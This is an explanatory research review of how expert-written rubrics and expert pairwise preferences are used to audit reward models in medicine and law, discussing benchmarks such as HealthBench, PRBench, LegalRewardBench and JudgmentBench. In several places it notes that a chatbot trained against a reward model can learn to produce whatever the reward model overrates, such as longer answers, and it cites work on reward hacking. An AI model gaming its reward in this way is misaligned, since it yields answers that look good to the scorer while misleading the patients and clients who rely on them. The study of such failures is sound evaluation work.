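# Expert-written rubrics and expert pairwise preferences as tests of reward models

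## What is a reward model audit, and why does it need experts?

A reward model is an AI model that scores or ranks another AI model's answers. Developers use its output to train that second model or to select among its answers. Reward models became a standard part of building chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of answers guide training. An audit of a reward model checks its scores against expert judgments that played no part in its training. In medicine and law, those judgments are usually either rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for one task, or comparisons, in which an expert picks the better of two answers. Few studies have scored the same reward model against both formats, so much of what researchers know comes from related evidence about how experts judge and how closely language models reproduce their judgments.

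In RLHF, people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model on those choices to predict which of two new answers people would pick. Finally, the chatbot answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a learned proxy for human preferences. No person reads each answer in the last stage, so if the reward model gives long answers high scores for no good reason, the chatbot's answers grow longer.

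### Forms of reward model

The oldest kind of reward model outputs a single score without giving reasons. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used this kind, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). In the usual construction, described in *RRC* (2026), a language model processes the prompt and the answer together, and a final layer converts its internal representation of the text into the score.

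Developers can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose language model which of two answers is better. *RightDiff* (2026) lists this approach, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", as a separate family from models trained to write a critique before deciding.

A more recent form combines a rubric with a grader, a language model that marks criteria or chooses between answers in place of an expert. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions this way. For each question, a larger language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. A grader then scored the small model's answers, either criterion by criterion or with one overall mark based on the whole rubric, and that score was the reward. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) attribute much of the method's appeal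 to the fact that developers can see which criteria an answer failed, which a bare score doesn't show.

The same language model can be a grader in one study and a reward model in another, depending on whether the study uses its scores for training. Evidence about graders therefore applies directly to prompted judges and rubric-based rewards, but only loosely to single-number reward models.

### Why lay labels fall short

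Public collections of preference data mostly record the choices of ordinary users. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians re-judge 7,034 medical pairs from such collections. The physicians' choices matched the users' labels only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A reward model that reproduced the users' labels perfectly would therefore contradict a physician on more than a third of these pairs. But the physicians also disagreed with each other. All three agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians therefore disagreed with the users' labels about 6 to 10 percentage points more often than they disagreed with each other.

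Lay judgment of legal advice carries a similar risk. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from a lawyer. They may have mistaken complicated wording for good advice, though the experiments did not test that. Willingness to act also does not measure whether the advice was sound.

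Both studies concern people, but *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines what can happen during training, in medical models that read images as well as text. Expert preferences are expensive, so developers often use a reference answer from the training data as the "preferred" answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The references tend to be short and structured, while the model's answers are long and explanatory. The medically decisive difference may be a single phrase, such as which side of the body a lesion is on. Because the reward tracked style, training on such pairs raised reward accuracy (how often the preferred answer got the higher reward) while medical accuracy stayed low.

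It is unclear whether general preferences transfer to law. Huang and colleagues tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, keeping only pairs in which a human annotator had confirmed the better answer. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to act as a judge, picked that answer in 86.9% of pairs, against 78.3% for the best model with special reward training. Huang and colleagues suggest that general-domain preferences hardly carry over to law, but size could also explain the gap, because none of the specially trained models had more than 8 billion parameters. In their comparison at equal size, the prompted Qwen3-8B reached 75.7%, and a reward model built on Qwen3-8B that outputs a single score reached 78.1%. General preference training seems to have helped a little in law, but it did not make up for a weaker underlying model.

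An audit needs experts mostly because nobody can write a complete answer key for this kind of work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal writing, defines an open-text answer as one for which no key can list every acceptable text. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong because it departs from the model solution. Keys still help with narrower questions. When Huang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer, its accuracy on decision tasks such as predicting a criminal sentence rose from 87.5% to 96.1%. Its accuracy on drafting legal documents rose only from 82.7% to 85.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy on drafting fell by about three points, but that is only about four of the 124 drafting pairs and may be noise. An audit therefore needs experts most on tasks where the law does not fix the answer, because a key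 helps least there.

### The two formats and where they come from

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had lawyers and finance professionals write a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. One criterion, "The response discusses IRC Section 355", carries negative points because that section of the US tax code is irrelevant to the question. This is an absence criterion, which penalises an error or unwanted content. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as the correct filing deadline. A grader decides whether each criterion is met, and the points add up to a score.

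Experts write less when they compare answers than when they write rubrics. In *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners read competing answers to a medical question and chose the better one on several dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality. The benchmark measures how often a reward model or grader makes the same choice.

Both formats are much older than AI. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a judge's impression of a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, so a judge will sometimes prefer the worse of two similar specimens. The more often this happens, the closer the two are in quality. In the simplest version of his law, if judges pick specimen A over specimen B 76% of the time, A is one unit better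 than B, where the unit is the typical size of the fluctuation. Thurstone added that judgments from several people can be pooled only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or ...". Two schools of lawyers who want different things from a brief would violate this condition, and an average of their choices might not describe what either school wants.

Rubrics come from the classroom. *A review of rubric use in higher education* gives the common definition of a rubric as a document that lists what counts in an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor. The review also found that rubrics tend to help markers interpret students' work more similarly. Some medical evaluations still use graded levels. The clinicians' scale in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), for example, runs from −2, for a dangerous or materially misleading answer, to +2, for a strong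 one. Rubrics such as PRBench's have replaced the levels with yes-or-no criteria, which a grader can mark one at a time.

### Four statistics

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer marked as better in the reference. If experts judged 100 pairs and the model's scores agree with them on 80, its pairwise accuracy is 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

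A Bradley-Terry score turns many comparisons into a strength for each answer, or for each model that writes answers. The idea is close to Thurstone's, with a slightly different curve. If *A* has strength $s_A$ and *B* has strength $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A lead of one point means that *A* should win about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Single-number reward models are commonly trained with this formula, by adjusting their scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. A higher score from such a model means "better than the alternative", and both answers may still be unsafe.

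Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after allowing for luck. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two raters who agree on 80% of criteria, where chance would give 65%, have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. These figures come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which used a version of kappa for more than two raters to measure agreement among three language models that sorted medical criteria by type. Kappa is well below the raw agreement here because it corrects for chance, which would account for much of the 80%.

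Macro-F1 is useful when one label is much more common than the other. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the rater's uses of that label that were right with the share of true cases that the rater found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", with equal weight. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time in the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. A rater that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", for a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the grader that OpenAI tested, had a macro-F1 of 0.709.

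### No neutral standard

All four statistics need a reference, but rubrics and pairwise preferences can disagree, and no formula removes that difficulty. Suppose a rubric gives one legal memo 40 points and another 31, but an experienced lawyer who reads both picks the second. The rubric may have a coverage gap, meaning that no criterion mentions a feature lawyers care about. Or the lawyer may have overlooked an invented citation that the rubric penalised, or favoured the second memo because it was longer. We can't tell from the two results alone which explanation is right. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that "each methodology is itself a definition of quality". If a reward model does well against comparisons and badly against rubrics, neither score is its true accuracy.

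Yang and colleagues describe three indirect ways around the problem, which earlier researchers developed largely in education. One is to measure how well raters agree under each format. This is easy to do, and a format that produces little agreement is a poor standard. But raters can agree for bad reasons. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with an answer's length, legal jargon and legible handwriting, and markers who all reward those features will agree very well.

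Researchers can also check judgments against outside indicators of quality. When a question has a verifiable answer, they can pair a right response with a wrong one and see whether the judge picks the right one. Legal work seldom allows this. Researchers could ask lawyers which of two briefs came from the winning side, but strong briefs can lose on bad facts, and weak ones can win when the law is plainly on their side. A format that predicted the winner might be measuring the strength of the case rather than the quality of the brief.

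Researchers can also build answers so that their order of quality is known in advance, then see which format recovers it. To test graders, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered one for about 3,000 HealthBench prompts. Graders of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had a rubric. This result depends on the alterations. Deleting a fact that the rubric lists favours the rubric, while muddling the argument in a way no criterion mentions favours a judge who reads the answer as a whole. Yang and colleagues used the same method with practising lawyers, on legal documents written to three intended levels of quality. Their dataset was the first public one in an expert field to collect both formats from one pool of experts on the same tasks.

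## How does each format test a reward model?

Rubrics and expert comparisons can both show whether a reward model ranks answers as experts would, but the two methods go wrong at different steps.

### Writing the criteria

OpenAI's researchers built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old diabetic woman who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for invented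 clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of the criteria are presence criteria, which reward content, and 22.5% are absence criteria. Completeness is the most common subject (39%), followed by accuracy (33%).

Akyürek and colleagues had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write PRBench's questions and rubrics. The questions came from the writers' own work or were ones that clients had asked them. In about 30% of cases, the writer first developed the question in a conversation of up to ten turns with a chatbot. The same person then wrote the rubric for the final answer. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range, such as 8 to 10 points for a critically important criterion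 or 1 to 3 for a slightly important one. This order was meant to make the weights less arbitrary.

The writers also had rules that each criterion should be atomic (covering only one thing), be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it, and contain all the information a marker needs. Together, the criteria should cover every aspect of a perfect answer without penalising any mistake twice. The writers didn't always follow these rules. One published criterion, from a finance task, awards 10 points only if the answer states all four steps of a plan, so an answer with three steps gets zero, the same as an answer with none.

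A second expert in the field reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the rules. Finally, experts who had not written the tasks judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they approved 93.9% of the criteria. This last check covers only the criteria that the writers thought of, so a rubric could pass it and still omit important ones.

Some faults in a rubric appear only when a grader applies it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, had a grader mark an empty answer against every criterion. The grader should have marked them all "not met". On the first run, it applied the penalty for refusing to answer in 14 of 30 tasks, because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. The developers reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

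### From points to a score

HealthBench and PRBench use the same scoring rule. A grader reads the conversation and the answer, and marks one criterion at a time. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the answer's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The score is the points earned, after subtracting penalties, divided by the positive points available. An answer to the diabetic woman that meets all four presence criteria and triggers neither penalty scores 22/22, or 1. If it meets all four but incurs the 8-point penalty for inventing clinical information, it scores (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64.

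Both benchmarks let a bad enough answer score below zero and set a floor of zero only on the average over all answers. But *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, and EvidenceAgentBench also sets a floor of zero for each answer. This can raise the average a lot. For example, scores of 0.6 and −0.4 average 0.1, but they average 0.3 if the −0.4 is first raised to zero. Clipping each answer is a bigger problem in an audit, because an answer at −0.1 and a much more dangerous one at −0.4 both end up at zero. The rubric scores then can't be used to check whether a reward model prefers the less dangerous answer.

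Another choice is whether avoiding an error should earn points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* turns each penalty around, so that an answer gains the points when it avoids the error. If $P$ is the total of the positive points and $N$ the total size of the penalties, the score becomes

$$s' = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i + N}{P + N}$$

Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent formula when they compare scores across categories of criteria. In the insulin example, $P$ is 22 and $N$ is 10. An empty answer's score rises from 0 to 10/32, or 0.31, and the score of the answer with invented information rises from 0.64 to 0.75. Two answers to the same question keep their order, because the formula adds the same amount to both and divides by the same total. But the gap between their scores shrinks, here by about a third, which matters for audits that use only pairs with a large enough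 gap.

Graders' marks also vary between runs. *RAR^2* (2026), which trains models with rubric scores, runs its evaluation grader three times on every criterion and averages the marks. A criterion marked as met in two of the three runs earns two-thirds of its points.

### Turning rubric scores into a test

The most direct test compares a grader's marks with experts' marks on each criterion. HealthBench's developers collected physicians' marks for this comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 marks from 186 of the 262 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. A typical combination has marks from two physicians. Inspect Evals' version compares the grader's mark with the physicians' majority and reports macro-F1, but there is no majority when two physicians disagree. For PRBench, two experts and several candidate graders marked the same answers to 101 tasks.

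This test works only for a reward model that marks criteria, such as a grader with a rubric, because a reward model that outputs a single number has no marks to compare. The HealthBench marks also cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe behaviours that recur across many conversations, such as sending someone to emergency care when needed. A grader could do well on these and worse on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for one conversation each.

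To test a reward model that outputs a single number, researchers can turn rubric scores into pairs. They take two answers to the same question and check whether the reward model scores the one with the higher rubric score higher. Researchers can do the same with any set of expert ratings. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers took scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, kept pairs with unequal ratings, and tested existing reward models on them.

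Rubric scores are a weaker check when the reward model is itself a grader applying a rubric. If the audit uses the same rubric, it misses whatever the rubric omits and can reveal only the grader's marking errors. A proper test requires either a rubric written by other experts or expert pairwise preferences.

### Testing with expert comparisons

A physician who knows which company's model wrote an answer may favour it for that reason, so studies usually hide the names. In *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical models that work with clinical audio, the interface also randomised the order of the questions and the position of the two answers. Each of six physicians made 120 comparisons. All six judged the same 18, so that the researchers could measure agreement, and each judged another 102 that no one else did. The work took each physician about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds per comparison.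 This is relatively little expert time, but it leaves physicians little chance to check details such as a dose.

Studies also differ in how they treat ties. *MedSonor* lets physicians call a tie and keeps ties as a separate category when measuring agreement. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, discard ties. A language model, rather than experts, labelled their 3,600 pairs of answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and only 1,220 pairs had a winner. Discarding ties makes accuracy easy to interpret, but the test then can't detect when a reward model gives one of two equally good answers a much higher score. In training, that difference would push the chatbot towards whatever feature caused it.

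The reward model then scores the two answers in each remaining pair. With $s(x, y)$ for its score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and rejected answers, pairwise accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s(x_i, y_i^+) > s(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the preferred answer scores higher and as 0 otherwise, so equal scores count as errors.

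Franzone and colleagues also tested language models without a separate scoring layer, scoring each answer by the probability the model gives to its text. Each additional word multiplies the total by another probability below one, so longer answers tend to score lower whatever their quality. On their legal pairs, Franzone and colleagues therefore averaged the log probability over the answer's tokens, the word pieces a model processes.

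A grader that reads both answers together may favour the one it sees first. Researchers commonly show it each pair in both orders, but they count the results differently. Huang and colleagues average the two verdicts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) counts a pair as a tie when the verdicts conflict. A grader that always picks the first answer would score 50% under the averaging rule but win no pairs under the tie rule, so accuracies from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

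*Med-RewardBench* uses expert pairwise preferences to test reward models on questions about medical images. Its developers wanted difficult questions, so they kept only those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Medical professionals then fixed or removed unclear questions, which left 1,026 cases. For each case, the developers sampled two answers from a pool written by twelve models, and three general practitioners chose the better one on six dimensions. The first answer was better 51.3% of the time across the benchmark, so a grader gains almost nothing by always picking it.

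The developers tested 32 models, most of them general-purpose or medical models prompted to act as judges, so the results mainly concern graders. OpenAI's o1 did best, at 68.9%. GPT-4o reached 52.1%, and the five medical models ranged from 51% to 58%. With about a thousand cases, each accuracy could be off by roughly three points either way from sampling error, so GPT-4o and the weakest medical model were not clearly better than guessing. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The overall figure also combines all six dimensions, so a grader can lose points for misjudging which answer is more creative even when it correctly identifies the more accurate one.

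To check their experts, the developers examined 84 uncertain cases and found that at least two of the three practitioners agreed on every answer. This is guaranteed when three people choose between two options, so it doesn't show that the experts were reliable. The developers also report that all three agreed on most dimensions, which is better evidence.

A choice between two answers contains little information. If a physician prefers the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the second contained a dangerous error or was just badly organised. Med-RewardBench addresses this by collecting a separate choice on each dimension. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians chose between two answers and also rated both for accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could subtract the rejected answer's rating from the chosen one's. A negative difference means the clinician chose the answer they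 had rated as less safe.

### When the two audits disagree

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and a physician writes a rubric with four criteria. An answer can earn up to 25 points: 10 for listing the signs that need urgent care, 6 for asking the child's age and weight, 4 for giving advice about fluids, and 5 for explaining what causes fever.

Answer A is short. It lists the warning signs and asks about age and weight, so it earns 16 of the 25 points, or 0.64. Answer B is long and meets all four criteria, so it scores 1. No criterion mentions doses, but B recommends too much paracetamol for a small child, so a physician who reads both answers prefers A.

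A reward model that scores B higher passes the rubric audit, because its ranking matches the rubric, but fails the comparison audit. A reward model that favours A gets the opposite results. Here the physician is right, and the rubric has a coverage gap.

Adding an absence criterion for the wrong dose reverses the order only if the penalty is larger than B's 9-point lead. With a penalty of 8 points, B earns 17 of 25 (0.68) and still beats A, but with a penalty of 10 it earns 15 (0.60) and loses. On PRBench's scale, −8 and −10 are both "critically detrimental", so two experts could agree that the wrong dose was among the worst possible errors and still write rubrics that rank these answers differently.

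Longer rubrics make the problem worse. No single criterion can deduct more than 10 points, so an answer that leads by more than 10 stays ahead after any one error, however dangerous. PRBench's legal rubrics have a median of 17 criteria, which is enough for an answer to build such a lead. Rubric writers can compensate by making penalties large relative to the rewards. EvidenceAgentBench deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation and awards a total of 5 for stating the right direction and size of an effect.

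Franzone and colleagues compare responses on one criterion at a time instead of adding points. When the retrieved legal texts contain the answer to a question, they first check whether each response attempts to answer it. If both do, they compare how well the texts support each response, then correctness, and finally completeness. The first difference decides the pair. Completeness counts only when the responses are equal on everything before it, so it can't make up for an unsupported claim. The drawback is that a slight difference in support outweighs any difference in completeness, even when a lawyer would think the missing material mattered more.

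### LegalRewardBench

Huang and colleagues combined both formats in LegalRewardBench, their benchmark of Chinese legal tasks. (An unrelated benchmark by Franzone and colleagues has the same name.) About 30 models answered the questions, and annotators with legal training then wrote rubrics based on reference answers. A few tasks used simple scoring rules. For predicted prison sentences, for example, an answer started with 100 points and lost one for each month of error. On the remaining tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the rubric to score each answer from 0 to 100.

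Huang and colleagues then selected pairs in which the better answer led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking these pairs, and the researchers kept only the 1,331 on which the student agreed with the automatic score. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79.2% of the time with ties included and 83.9% with ties excluded. People agreed with the automatic scores at similar rates, 79.9% and 86.1%.

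Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy of 86.85%, and the roughly 78% of the best specially trained models, apply only to pairs that remained after two rounds of filtering. The first round removed close calls. The second removed pairs on which a student and the rubric score disagreed, which would have shown whether a reward model follows the rubric or the student. If the 80% agreement rate holds for the pairs that entered the second round, that round removed about a fifth of them. If Claude Opus 4.7 had done no better than guessing on that fifth, its accuracy on all the pairs that entered the round would have been about 79%. Because of this filtering, its 86.85% also doesn't show that it judges legal answers better than the students, even though they agreed with each other less often than that.

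The students weren't an independent check on the rubric either, because they could see it and were told to compare the answers mainly by it. They could give weight to a serious professional error that the rubric missed, but only if the two answers were otherwise similar on the rubric. A student following these instructions should have chosen B in the fever example, because B's rubric score was far higher. The pair would then have entered the benchmark with the answer containing the wrong dose marked as better. A student who ignored the instructions and chose A would have removed the pair, so the benchmark couldn't reward a model for noticing the dose in either case.

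Length may also have helped some models. The preferred answers are a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks such as sentencing prediction, so a reward model that simply favored longer answers would probably beat 50% on these pairs. Longer legal answers may well be better, since they can show more of the reasoning. Comparing each model with a rule that always picks the longer answer would show how much length matters.

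LegalRewardBench is still useful for predicting how well a reward model selects answers. Huang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and each of ten reward models picked the answer it scored highest. Ranked by the quality of their picks, the reward models came out in almost the same order as on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude Opus 4.5, the best selector, raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, while the weakest reward model did slightly worse than using a single answer without selection. The evidence isn't fully independent, because one of the two tests, LawBench, also supplied 182 of the benchmark's pairs. Selection is also an easier test of a reward model than training, where the chatbot can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

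Training on legal pairs gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. A version that writes out its judgment rose from 75.7% to 79.0%. A version that outputs a single score reached 73.0%, below the untrained model's result when prompted as a judge.

### Does giving the rubric to a reward model help?

A reward model should judge better when it is given a rubric that captures what experts want. Huang and colleagues ran a related experiment in which the models wrote their own rubrics before comparing the answers. Accuracy hardly changed for most models. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 86.9% to 86.0% and GPT-4o from 74.6% to 75.9%, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' rubrics were too general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness instead of specific legal points.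 The result therefore shows little about rubrics written by lawyers.

I expect that supplying the annotators' rubrics would have raised accuracy more, but the gain would have been partly circular, because those rubrics had been used to help decide which answer counted as better. The gain from the reference answers, which raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to 91.8%, may also be partly circular, because the annotators had based their rubrics on those answers.

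Gunjal and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their test with altered HealthBench answers, where a rubric made graders of every size more accurate and helped the smallest most. To build the test, they used OpenAI's o3 to make each approved answer worse, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing a specific dose with vague advice, and kept 3,027 pairs after manual screening. The graders scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers helped more than rubrics written without them.

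Part of this benefit may come from the design. The reference answers were probably the same approved answers that appeared in the pairs, in which case each rubric came from one of the two answers it was then used to compare. A grader also gets credit only when it scores the approved answer higher, so it gets none for giving both answers an 8. Specific criteria may help a small grader partly by leading it to give different scores to answers it would otherwise score equally.

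Experts can check whether altered answers really are worse. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reward models for psychological counselling, pairs counsellors' replies from published and simulated cases with replies that language models had made subtly harmful. Three licensed practitioners independently chose between the replies in 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. They picked the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of the pairs, and their majority vote matched the intended order in 96%. The labels are therefore probably sound, but the high agreement also suggests that most pairs were fairly easy for a practitioner. A reward model could do well on them and still do poorly at choosing between two competent replies.

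## Which format better recovers a known difference in quality?

JudgmentBench contains documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers recovered that order much better by comparing documents than by using rubrics, and each comparison took less than half as long as a rubric evaluation. But the better documents were almost always longer, and a follow-up test suggests that length explains much of the lawyers' success. The evidence covers only lawyers and graders, as the researchers did not train or test a reward model.

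### How the lawyers judged

Researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey released JudgmentBench in May 2026. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's private BigLaw Bench, whose 100 tasks imitate the work of large US law firms. Sixteen of the 30 concern transactions and 14 concern litigation. One task asks for an indemnification clause to be rewritten in the client's favour, and another asks for questions to put to potential jurors. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. The rubrics contain presence criteria, which cover substance, structure and style, and absence criteria, which cover faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

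Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer. Its instructions listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The "known" order of quality is therefore the order set in the instructions. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several methods for varying the quality of answers and found this one realistic. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences small. When GPT-5.4 compared answers to the same task, it preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. With some other methods, its preferences matched the intended order in as many as 90% of pairs, but those methods might have made the comparisons trivial.

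Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large firms and took part pro bono, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and switched format after each one. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored three answers, one from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw three such answers in all three possible pairs and had to choose a winner each time. No lawyer used both formats on the same task, so nobody compared answers they had just scored with a rubric. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, which works out to about 17 lawyers per task in each format.

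### Two measures of the same judgments

The lawyers picked the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used rubrics, the higher-level answer got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the formats runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also pooled all the judgments on each task and ranked the three levels, using Bradley-Terry scores for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each ranking matched the intended one. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a reversed order and 0 on average for a random one. The mean across tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

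This gap looks far larger than the first, mainly because pooling cancels individual errors. If 17 lawyers compare two levels and each independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. A 13-point gap between individuals therefore becomes a 29-point gap between majorities.

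Having only three levels to rank stretches the gap further. If $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and its recovered rank, the correlation for three levels is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum d^2$$

With three quality levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. It is 1 when all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and negative for larger mistakes. The pooled comparisons put all three levels in the right order in at least 22 of the 30 tasks. The average rubric scores put any given pair of levels in the right order in only 53 to 60% of tasks, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

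The measure that matters depends on the audit. Developers who want to rank a few models can pool many judgments, and pooled comparisons were almost perfectly accurate in this study. But pairwise accuracy treats the label on each pair as correct. If a single lawyer supplied each label, about a third of the labels in this study would contradict the intended order. Extra lawyers correct such errors only if most lawyers would choose correctly and their mistakes are independent. With a rubric, extra lawyers bring the average score closer to whatever the rubric rewards, so they can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

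Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric. A lawyer therefore needed roughly 6 minutes to compare the three answers to a task and 14 minutes to score them. The scoring time excludes the time experts spent writing the rubrics, which matters less when each rubric is used to score many answers.

### Why the rubric scores recovered so little

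The lawyers' rubric scores varied widely rather than clustering near full marks, but most of the individual criteria failed to separate the levels. Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers from different levels earned on the same presence criterion, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, it earned more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. One possible reason is that a criterion may check only whether a memo identifies a change-of-control clause, so a memo that merely names the clause gets the same points as one that works out its consequences.

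Penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results. Without them, the average scores put excellent above intermediate in 63% of tasks instead of 57%, and good above intermediate in 63% instead of 60%. The figure for excellent against good stayed at 53%.

Deductions mattered much more when GPT-5.4 did the marking. From intermediate to excellent answers, the points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3 on average, but its deductions grew from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent answers ended up with slightly fewer points. GPT-5.4 was instructed to deduct points for every occurrence of a fault, which gave longer answers more chances to lose them. Without the deductions, it scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. It is unclear which scoring was right. If the longer answers did contain more invented facts, the deductions were deserved, and "excellent" was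 the wrong label for some of those answers.

All eight graders that Yang and colleagues tested did better with comparisons. The table gives the win rates of five of them and of the lawyers.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

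Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. This doesn't show that it judges legal work better, because always picking the answer with more words would have recovered that order 99.3% of the time.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.4-mini's rankings of the levels had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the lawyers', compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4's. With rubrics, the figures were only 0.24 and 0.20. But some of GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with the lawyers may come from both favoring long or neatly formatted answers. Surface features such as length, readability and the number of headings predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The scores were 0.67 for the lawyers' choices and 0.57 for GPT-5.4's.

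### How much of the advantage was length?

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as good ones. The lawyers did more than pick the longer answer, since that alone would have given them a win rate of 99%. Their win rate also didn't rise steadily as the difference in length grew. But they could still have given the longer answer some credit for its length.

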